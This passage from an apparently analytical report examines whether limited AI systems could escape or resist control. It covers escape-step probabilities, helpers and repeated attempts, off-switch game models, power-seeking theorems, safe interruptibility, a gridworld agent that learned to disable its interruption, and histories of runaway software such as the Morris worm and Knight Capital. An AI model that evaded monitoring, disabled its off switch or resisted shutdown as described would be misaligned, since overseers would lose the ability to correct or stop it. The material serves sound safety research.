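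If he is right, escape requires an agent that has open-ended goals as well as general ability. But his argument also suggests that generality is the wrong thing to worry about. A system with an open-ended goal might resist people even if it is much more limited than a translation system with vast knowledge, which might never resist anyone.

Carlsmith accepts that specialised systems could do much of the world's work, but he thinks they can together form an agent. He imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that should score well, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for further systems. None of them is trying to maximise the company's earnings, but the combination plans strategically toward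 that end. The company in this example designed the combination to do so, but Carlsmith thinks the same thing could happen by accident when many systems interact. Drexler himself lists the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

Drexler and Carlsmith also disagree about demand. Drexler sees no compelling value in general agents that transform themselves, whereas Carlsmith thinks the usefulness of strategically aware planners is the strongest reason to expect them. According to Aguirre, AI companies were increasingly turning to autonomous, expert-level, general-purpose agents by 2025. This trend supports Carlsmith's view, although Drexler's scheme also allows agents that perform bounded tasks.

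### The arithmetic of the weakest link

Suppose an escape takes six steps. The system has to notice that people may shut it down, make a plan, get past the monitoring, reach another computer, pay to keep running there, and adapt when people respond. If it has a 90% chance of completing each step, given that it has completed the earlier ones, its chance of completing all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If its chance at one step falls to 5%, its chance of completing all six falls to 0.9⁵ × 0.05, or about 3%.

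The system's overall chance of success cannot exceed its chance at the weakest step. Making it perfect at the other five steps would raise the overall chance only from 3% to 5%, while raising its chance at the weakest step to 50% would bring the overall chance to about 30%.

Adding steps to a task lowers a system's chance of completing it, much as one unreliable step does. Aguirre points out that a system needs to be 97% reliable at each step to complete a 20-step task about half the time, and that people do such tasks constantly. They can do so partly because they notice and fix their mistakes. If a system succeeds at a step 80% of the time, but always notices a failure and gets one more try with the same odds, its chance of completing that step is 96%. Small improvements in self-correction can therefore make a large difference over a long task.

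Calculations like these are easy to abuse. Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities in his own argument about existential catastrophe, and he lists three ways in which this can mislead. All three apply to escape:

- People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really succeeded. A system that has already fooled a competent security team is probably better at adapting than it seemed beforehand.
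- People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the total. Someone could divide "reach another computer" into four smaller steps and get a lower number without making escape any harder.
- The conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false. A system whose owner pays for the server does not have to earn money.

The arithmetic also affects the three kinds of limited system differently. The starting figures in this table are invented, and only the comparison matters.

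| System | Chance at each step | One attempt | One attempt, after a helper raises one of its weakest steps to 90% | At least one success in 50 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uneven** | 90% at five steps, 5% at one | 3% | 53% | 78% |
| **Broad but weak** | 60% at all six | 5% | 7% | 91% |
| **Specialist** | 99% at one step, 0% at five | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The uneven system and the broad but weak one look about equally harmless in a single attempt, but for different reasons. The uneven system lacks only one ability it would need to be dangerous, so a helper makes a huge difference to it. The broad but weak system is mediocre at everything and gains little from help with one step but a great deal from repeated attempts. The specialist gains from neither a helper nor repeated attempts.

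### Helpers

The most direct reply to the weakest-link argument is that a system doesn't need every ability itself. Carlsmith suggests that an AI system might get people to work for it by paying them, promising them wealth or power, persuading them that its cause is just, or threatening them. Other AI systems could also fill a gap, as could a harness, which can supply a small model with knowledge it lacks.

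Some of the missing abilities looked fairly easy to add. Aguirre reviewed the abilities in which the general-purpose systems of mid-2024 fell short of human experts and estimated how each would reach human level. For planning, he gave an 85% chance that developers would reach that level by combining existing models with known techniques. For agency, the ability to act in pursuit of goals, he gave 90%.

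This reply is stronger against the claim that a single model must have general intelligence than against the claim that the model and its helpers must have it as a group. If a model, its harness and three human accomplices can together do everything an escape requires, the group may be generally intelligent, and the people in it certainly are. If the model were a specialist system, the helper would have to do five of the six steps, and it would be more natural to say that the helper had escaped, using the system as a tool.

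Helpers also create new weak points. Police can arrest an accomplice, and a company can cut off a service the system relies on. Once the person who launched a system abandons it, the system gets no more help with adaptation, the step for which the case that general intelligence is needed is strongest.

### Repeated attempts

A person trying to escape from prison may get only one chance, but software can run as many copies, each making its own attempt. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of 200 copies succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

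That figure assumes the attempts are independent, but copies of the same model are not very independent because they have the same gaps in their knowledge. If 2% means that each copy would get through about one time in 50, depending on luck such as whether a guard is looking, then 200 attempts do give 98%. If it instead means there is a 2% chance that the model can find a method that works every time, then the 200 copies will all succeed or all fail, and the chance of an escape is still 2%. The truth for most models is probably somewhere in between.

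The 98% figure also holds only if failures raise no alarm. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting people who then shut down every copy. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of escape and a 4.9% chance of being caught, so the system escapes before it is caught only about 29% of the time. Even if just one failure in a hundred raises the alarm, the chance of escape drops from 98% to about 67%, so weak monitoring can still help a lot against a system that depends on luck.

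Carlsmith calls early failures of this kind "warning shots" and expects people to see some in comparatively weak systems. But he does not think people can rely on them continuing, because more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts people would detect. Weaker systems, which need more attempts, are therefore also more likely to be caught.

Repeated attempts don't help a system that completely lacks a skill. A chess engine with no representation of its computer cannot plan an escape from it, and neither can a billion such engines. The difference between a 2% chance and no chance is therefore enormous, but 50 failures in 50 attempts may not be enough to distinguish the two, because a model with a 2% chance would fail all 50 about 36% of the time.

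### Arguments for a lower threshold

One argument for a threshold below general intelligence treats the conflict between an AI and the people who want to correct it as a game. The AI wins if it achieves its goal despite their efforts, and it counts as uncontrollable if it can evade or counter nearly all of those efforts. To win, it needs only enough skill and knowledge to beat the opponents it actually faces, even if people are better than it at other things. Manipulating people might be very useful, while moving around or handling tools might hardly matter.

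This is a good objection to requiring human-level ability in every area, but it lowers the threshold less than it seems to. The AI in this argument still has to model the real world, make a plan, carry it out, check the results and revise the plan. It also has to recognise that it is part of the plan, which Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. It can do without some human abilities, especially physical ones, but it needs most of those that make planning possible.

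The argument also assumes that the contest is enough like a game for a limited set of skills to decide it. AI has beaten people at many games, but a losing chess player cannot switch off the opponent or change how the pieces move. People losing to an AI can effectively do both, and the range of skills the AI needs depends on how far they go. It may need only a few skills to evade one inattentive administrator, but nearly every skill to evade a government that has decided to find every copy of it.

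Turchin and Denkenberger also arrive at a low threshold, but with a different argument. They classify global catastrophes, meaning human extinction or the end of civilisation, by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause the disaster, and they argue that narrow AI could cause one. Their main example is a computer virus with some elements of AI. It could adapt to many types of hardware, search for security holes with superhuman skill, and write emails that trick people into installing it, without being able to improve itself. The damage would depend mostly on the machines it infected. A virus that reached nuclear weapon controls would not need to infect many machines, while other catastrophes would require billions of sophisticated robots.

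They assume a world full of dangerous, connected hardware and someone willing to write a virus, and they think history shows that virus writers have never been scarce. They also use "narrow" loosely. A program that models its surroundings, adapts to them and holds a conversation is better described as broad but weak, or as uneven, than as a specialist like a chess engine.

Turchin and Denkenberger's classification of AI disasters includes none in which a narrow AI pursues goals that conflict with human values. The disasters they list for narrow AI include accidents, attacks, reckless decisions and software faults. The first disaster they list under conflicting goals is the treacherous turn, which appears only once AI has become more capable than most humans. They describe narrow AI as "primarily dependent on humans", so they doubt that methods for controlling a superintelligence would help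 to control it. In their scheme, an AI with limited abilities could destroy civilisation, but only a far more capable one would rebel. They therefore disagree with Bostrom less than their low threshold suggests.

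## Formal models and simple simulated agents that avoid being switched off

A program much simpler than a chess engine has learned to disable its own off switch. This happened entirely within a small simulation, so nobody was in danger, but it shows that resisting shutdown can require very little intelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger's classification has no category for a narrow AI that works against people in this way.

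A machine that is off cannot do its task, so the task itself can be a reason to stay on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this point in response to some people's argument that a machine will not resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The paper quotes its co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

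Most work on this subject uses reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program (the agent) takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

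Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) that, in certain environments, optimal policies for most reward functions keep more options open. Suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down, which leads to one end state, or stay on and then settle in any of three others. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore optimal for a quarter of reward assignments, and staying on is optimal for three quarters. If staying on led to 99 end states, it would be optimal 99% of the time.

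The rewards do not have to be random. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be distributed among the four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the 4 lands on a state that the agent can reach only by staying on. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take any reward function, rearrange which states get which rewards, and count how many rearrangements favour each option. They prove that policies that maximise average reward over an unlimited future tend not to end up in any particular resting state. Shutdown is usually a single resting state with no way out, so these policies tend to avoid it.

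They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, whereas survival leaves thousands of possible futures open. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues call this power-seeking because they define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

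POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the total reward that the best policy can collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only keep receiving the reward for that one state, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

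How much the agent values later rewards also matters. Suppose staying on leads first to a corridor and then to the three end states. An agent that counts only its next reward would compare the corridor with shutdown, and each would be better half the time. This fits Drexler's point that surviving until next week doesn't help a translation system with its current translation.

None of this requires the agent to know what it is. In the four-state example, a single stored instruction, "stay on and go to the second state", can be an optimal policy, but an optimal policy in the real world would require abilities far beyond any person's. The theorem therefore applies easily to a specialist in a tiny world and to a hypothetical perfect planner in the real one, but its implications for the systems in between are much less clear.

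### Why the counting can mislead

Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents usually observe only part of their surroundings, and that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also note that designers don't choose rewards at random, although they think it may be hard to choose one that doesn't create bad incentives.

Turner later became much more critical of the result. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his online post about the result, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that it treats rewards unrealistically. In training, rewards adjust the agent's internal settings, and the agent does not necessarily end up pursuing the reward. For example, the coin-collecting agent described earlier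 was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to go to a particular spot. Turner's follow-up work no longer requires policies to be optimal and treats rewards more realistically.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting what agents will do by counting the states they can reach. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the small example, nine Dreamland states would outnumber the three ordinary end states, and entering Dreamland would be optimal for three quarters of reward assignments. If agents behaved like this, designers could easily solve the problem by adding enough Dreamland states. If agents would instead treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, then the number of states was not a good guide to their behavior in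 the original argument either. The second possibility is more plausible, and it weakens that argument considerably.

Thorstad also denies that we can learn much about any actual agent by rearranging rewards. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her, but having three bad options and one good one does not make a crime likely. How the person came to have their values matters much more, and the theorem does not model how an agent acquires its values. He also objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. This objection is a serious problem for arguments about human extinction, but it matters less for whether a limited system could resist its operators, since avoiding shutdown is already resistance.

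Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the result to trained agents in situations outside their training. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, they assume roughly that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it perform optimally in training. If training never included shutdown, it doesn't determine the reward for being shut down, so the same argument from counting reward functions can be applied again. But this still assumes that goals are chosen at random, now in unfamiliar situations rather than familiar ones. Real training methods favour some ways of generalising over others, and nobody can yet predict very well which ones.

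A more sympathetic paper, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power helps with many goals. However, an agent's options often cannot be ranked by how much power they bring, and the idea is then little help in predicting its behaviour. It helps more when the agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which few limited systems will have. Shutdown may be an exception, since a machine that is off has no options.

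These objections weaken the counting argument more than the coffee argument. Designers choose goals for particular tasks, not at random, and a machine usually has to be on to do its task.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. Their model has one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action worth *u* to the person, and it aims to maximise that value but is uncertain about *u*. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by proposing the action and letting the person decide whether to switch it off.

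Acting is worth E[*u*], the average value of the action given the robot's beliefs. If the person knows *u* and chooses rationally, deferring is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], because the person allows the good actions and blocks the bad ones. Suppose *u* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 by leaving the person in control of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information about what the person wants.

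The result fails if the robot is certain of *u*. A robot that is sure *u* is +10 expects 10 whether it acts or defers to a perfect judge, so it gains nothing by deferring. If it believes there is even a small chance the person will switch it off by mistake, it does better to disable the switch.

Even an uncertain robot can have reason to disable its off switch if the person makes mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever the value of *u*, deferring in the example is worth 6 − 10*e*. Deferring is then better than acting directly only if *e* is below 40%, which is also the probability that the robot's action is bad. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it should disable the switch once the person's error rate passed 5%. The more confident the robot is, the fewer errors the person can make before the robot should stop deferring. This is sometimes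 appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

One version of the off-switch game assumes that the person is more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty by itself does not guarantee that it will.

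The result can also fail if the robot has another way to learn what the person wants, because it might then disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself. Designers cannot simply make the robot extremely uncertain about what the person wants, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions. This problem is worse when the robot has more actions to choose from.

For limited systems, the most important failure comes from treating the person as part of the environment. Suppose the robot expects the switch to shut it off at random half the time. Deferring is then worth half of 2, or 1, and acting is still worth 2, so the robot disables the switch. In this model, leaving the switch alone takes more understanding than disabling it, because the robot has a positive reason to defer only if it understands that the person has preferences and that pressing the switch is evidence about them.

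### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

An agent can also leave its off switch alone without understanding people, if its learning rule ignores interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced the idea of "safe interruptibility" in 2016, and newspapers described it as Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents learning together, calls that description misleading. Installing a kill switch is easy, but it is hard to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

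*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot learns from these shutdowns as if they were part of the job, a trip outside is worth about 0.5, and it will stay indoors. It learns to avoid the place where people press the shutdown button, without ever touching the button itself. An operator could easily mistake this for a preference for sorting.

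A safely interruptible agent, by their definition, ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent does this can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates Q(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target:

- The Q-learning target is *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*), which uses the best action available in the next state.
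- The Sarsa target is *r* + γ Q(*s′*, *a′*), which uses the action that the agent actually takes next.

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as the operator forcing the agent to take a certain action. Q-learning estimates the value of the next state using only the best action there, so the forced action doesn't affect the estimate. Sarsa includes the forced action, so its estimates fall wherever interruptions are common.

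A proof in "Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 that can earn 0.9 per step in a safe place or 1 per step in a place where the operator may interrupt it. Without interruptions, the safe place is worth 1.8 and the other place is worth 2. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the value of the second place falls to 1.75 or less. A Sarsa agent then learns to stay in the safe place, whereas a Q-learning agent keeps returning to the place where the operator interrupts it. A small change stops Sarsa from learning to avoid interruptions: the agent updates its estimates with an action it would have chosen itself instead of the one the operator forced.

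These guarantees hold only in the long run and under certain conditions. For example, the agent must be able to keep exploring, so the operator cannot interrupt it every time from the start. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether every learning method is easy to fix. They mentioned policy search, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, as an unclear case.

They also proved that designers could make even an idealised agent safely interruptible, in a somewhat weaker sense. No real computer could run this agent, which learns to act optimally in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. Great intelligence therefore does not guarantee resistance to interruption, and an agent with only a small table of numbers may still learn to avoid being interrupted.

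*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes a different remedy. When the operator presses the button, the agent's inputs switch to a simulation in which it seems to keep working and earning reward. As far as the agent can tell, it loses no reward when interrupted, so it has no reason to avoid interruptions. This should work well on an agent that cannot tell a simulation from the real world, but a system with good situational awareness might recognize the simulation. Some safeguards may therefore be more reliable on limited systems than on capable ones.

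### A button in a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, tested these ideas on simple agents in small worlds made of square cells, where an agent can move only up, down, left or right. One of these worlds represents a warehouse. The agent has to reach a goal through a narrow corridor, where it often needs to stop to avoid colliding with workers. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the end of the episode. A button elsewhere in the grid turns off the freezing mechanism, but reaching it takes a detour.

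The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task with a language-model agent, reports a score of 42 for going straight to the goal in 8 steps, if the agent does not freeze, and 38 for going by way of the button, which takes 12 steps.

The difference of 4 points is small, but freezing lowers the score far more. A frozen agent keeps losing a point per step and finishes at −100, so the direct route averages 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29, compared with a certain 38 for pressing the button. Pressing the button is the better choice unless the chance of freezing is below about 3%. The designers rewarded the agent for arriving and penalized it for taking time, much as an employer might with a delivery robot, but they did not tell it to value its own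 survival.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow. Both used small neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each and took as input a grid of numbers showing what was in each cell. Neither had a separate model of how the grid worked or any representation of itself as a machine that people had built, so both lacked the planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith requires.

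A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow is based on Q-learning, and the interruptions did not affect the behavior it learned, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But this result depended on a slight change that Leike and colleagues made to their program, so that when the freezing mechanism replaced the agent's chosen move with another, Rainbow learned from the move that actually took place.

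The researchers trained each agent 20 times, for a million steps each time, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. They also needed a lot of tuning to get the agents to earn high rewards at all. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such a simple agent can learn to disable an off switch, but it gives little indication of how often this would happen without the tuning.

### Why the behaviour stays in the grid

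A2C resisted interruption in the grid, but the researchers could end the program whenever they liked. The button in the grid was not connected to the computer that ran the experiment, and the agent could neither affect the real off switch nor detect that one existed. The agent learned that walking to a certain cell in this grid leads to more points.

Even a small change to the grid might have defeated the agent. In another world built by Leike and colleagues, agents learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. When the researchers moved the bridge by one cell, the agents scored about −75 on average, and some ran straight into the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The researchers did not run this test with the off switch, but an agent trained in the same way would probably do no better if someone moved the button. Real operators can also move the switch or add a second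 one.

The agent also needed a great deal of practice. Freezing ended only the current episode, and the agent began the next with everything it had learned. An agent that people shut down for good learns nothing from it. To learn to resist by trial and error, an agent has to be interrupted many times, keep learning afterwards, and come across a way to prevent the interruptions.

An agent moving at random in a small grid will soon find the button. If disabling the switch instead required typing a particular ten-character command on a keyboard with 50 keys, the chance of typing it at random would be about one in 10¹⁷. An agent that already knew something about computers might not have to find the command by chance, which is one reason shutdown tests on language models are a separate kind of evidence. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also places language model agents in the off-switch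 grid. The same caution about motives applies to these agents, and *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) notes that a model's choice to keep running in a test does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

A specialist system can therefore learn to avoid shutdown without any concept of itself, if the switch is part of its environment and within its reach, and if being stopped reduces its reward. These conditions could also hold outside a simulation. A warehouse robot that keeps learning on the job might come to avoid the aisles where workers tend to press its stop button, without anyone noticing why. That would be real resistance, and it could injure someone. But the workers could still take out the battery, and the robot would have no response to that unless it had been through it many times before.

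## The record of narrow software that outran its operators

In November 1988, a program that could not learn disrupted most of the major research centres in the United States, and the student who wrote it tried and failed to stop it. People have often been unable to stop ordinary software for minutes, days or even years, even though it did little or nothing to resist. The agent in the gridworld, by contrast, resisted interruption but was easy to stop.

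Some of these programs got out of control by copying themselves, and others by acting faster than people could react. People might also come to depend on software so heavily that they cannot switch it off, but for a whole society this is still a prediction.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell University. He wanted to show how poor computer network security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his criminal conviction. He gave his worm four ways into a computer: a flaw in a mail program, a flaw in a program that looks up information about users, a feature that lets trusted computers connect without a password, and password guessing.

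Morris meant the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. Many copies would slow a computer down and reveal the worm, so the worm first checked whether a computer already had a copy. But Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely answer "yes". He therefore programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

Morris's worm copied itself onto computers that already had it one time in seven, which was far too often. Suppose every computer on a network already has the worm, and each copy tries 14 computers an hour. Two of those attempts produce a new copy, so the number of copies triples every hour and is 729 times as large after six hours. If Morris had chosen one in 700, the number would have grown by only 2% an hour. He had also arranged for the worm to disappear when a computer shut down, but computers typically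 shut down only every week or two.

Morris released the worm on the evening of 2 November and soon saw that it was spreading much faster than he had expected. He contacted a friend at Harvard, and an anonymous warning went out from there in the early hours of 3 November. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* (1988), an hour-by-hour chronology, describes the warning as the first message to explain how one of the attacks worked. The warning also told people how to block another attack, but the worm had clogged the network and the message got through too late. Morris knew more about the program than anyone else and wanted it to stop, but he had not built in any way to send it commands.

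Removing the worm from one computer at a time did not work well either. At the University of Utah, reinfection drove the load on one machine (roughly, the number of programs competing for its processor) to 27, and its manager shut the machine down. The load later reached 37, even though he was continually removing copies of the worm.

Press reports said the worm had infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, that number was reportedly extrapolated to the whole network from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's estimate that the worm had infected 10% of its own machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million.

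The worm could not change its four methods. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had posted repairs for both software flaws by late 3 November, and most sites were free of the worm by the following evening. Many sites had protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, but GAO notes that this also made it harder for them to hear about the repairs. Some stayed offline for up to a week, according to *The Morris Worm*, the FBI's account of the case.

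### Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. It infected several million computers, many of which did not have the patch installed. It also resisted removal by turning off Windows updates and blocking the websites of security companies, but only because its creators had programmed it to do so.

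Every day, Conficker generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. Its creators needed to register only one of them to take command of every infected computer. A coalition of security researchers, Microsoft and the organisations that manage internet addresses started registering the addresses first. Conficker's creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the coalition had to get help from address registries around the world.

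The coalition kept Conficker's creators from making much use of the infected computers. But it could not order the worm to delete itself, because Conficker accepted only instructions signed with its creators' cryptographic key. Hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected years later.

The worm changed only when its creators released new versions. After they stopped, its numbers fell as people repaired or replaced their computers. It persisted partly because owners had little reason to remove a mostly inactive worm from an old computer, rather than because it could adapt.

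In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year, another worm, NotPetya, caused more than $10 billion in damage. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that both worms used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, halted most of WannaCry's spread on its first day, largely by accident. He noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it for about $10 to track infections. The program was designed to quit if that address responded, an instruction its developers could easily have left out.

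The NotPetya worm first spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to reach others on the same network, even if those had been patched. It mostly searched for targets within networks it had already entered, which limited its spread. But victims could not recover their encrypted data even by paying the ransom. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its systems with the help of one computer in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the worm reached it.

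NotPetya caused far more than $1.4 billion in damage, the level at which Stix and colleagues stop classing an event as a mere deviation. The program stopped spreading fairly soon, so victims spent much longer recovering from the harm than anyone spent trying to regain control of the software.

Guan and colleagues say that patching the fixed set of security holes a worm exploits has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. This is broadly right, although NotPetya also used stolen passwords, which shows that one patch may not protect a computer. Guan and colleagues have built a worm that uses a language model to devise a new attack for each machine, and patching a fixed set of holes may not stop it.

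### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, prices in American financial markets collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the official investigation's timeline, which centres on the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. All times are Eastern.

- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an automated program.
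- **2:45:28 p.m.** The program has sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy have fallen below 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halts trading in the contract.
- **2:45:33 p.m.** Trading resumes after five seconds. Prices stabilise and soon begin to rise.
- **3:08 p.m.** The contract is back to nearly its earlier price, and most other securities have recovered too.

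The company had instructed the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If frightened traders then tripled the volume to 30,000, it would try to sell 2,700, even if the price was collapsing. A human trader would probably have noticed the falling price and waited.

The official account treats this program as the trigger, but other software was also involved. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. These firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The crash may not have involved any malfunction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading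 to Loss of Control* makes the general point that a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended.

People had no time to intervene at the worst moment. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate that the price fell 12.75 points, or about 1%, in roughly half a second. The safeguard, a pause in trading, worked because the exchange had installed it beforehand. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place, so buyers had a chance to return.

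The safeguard covered only that one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled many of them. Another such episode, a "flash rally" in US government bonds, occurred on 15 October 2014, according to a note for the London School of Economics (LSE).

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

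Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded so that it could stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

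In July 2012, Knight replaced an old function, Power Peg, with new code that reused its activation signal. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the signal would still start Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop.

- **8:01 a.m.** A Knight computer starts to send staff automated e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens. Knight did not design these messages as alerts, and nobody acts on them.
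- **9:30 a.m.** The market opens. The faulty server starts to send an endless stream of orders. Senior staff notice unusually large holdings in one of the firm's accounts but cannot quickly tell where they come from.
- **During the next 45 minutes.** The technology team looks for the cause while the system continues to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they remove the new code from the seven servers that are working correctly. Those servers then start running Power Peg too.
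- **About 10:15 a.m.** Knight stops sending the orders. In response to 212 small customer orders, it has made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's software made nearly 1,500 trades a second, at an eventual cost of about $10 million a minute. It had no goal of continuing to trade. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the part that was trading.

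Knight could have disconnected the software from the market at any time, and doing so would have cost much less than $460 million. The staff did not know what was wrong, however, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The account that filled with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block an order. The SEC mentions in a footnote that one of Knight's trading groups did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when their losses became too large, but Knight had not put one on the system that failed.

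The mistaken repair is one of the most worrying parts of the case, because a fast system can turn a wrong guess into a large loss before anyone notices the error. People usually assume that an attempted fix will at worst do nothing.

### Could people become too dependent to switch software off?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control through many small steps, each of which looks sensible by itself. The paper's premise is that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. People can strike, emigrate or refuse to buy, so institutions have to take some account of what they want.

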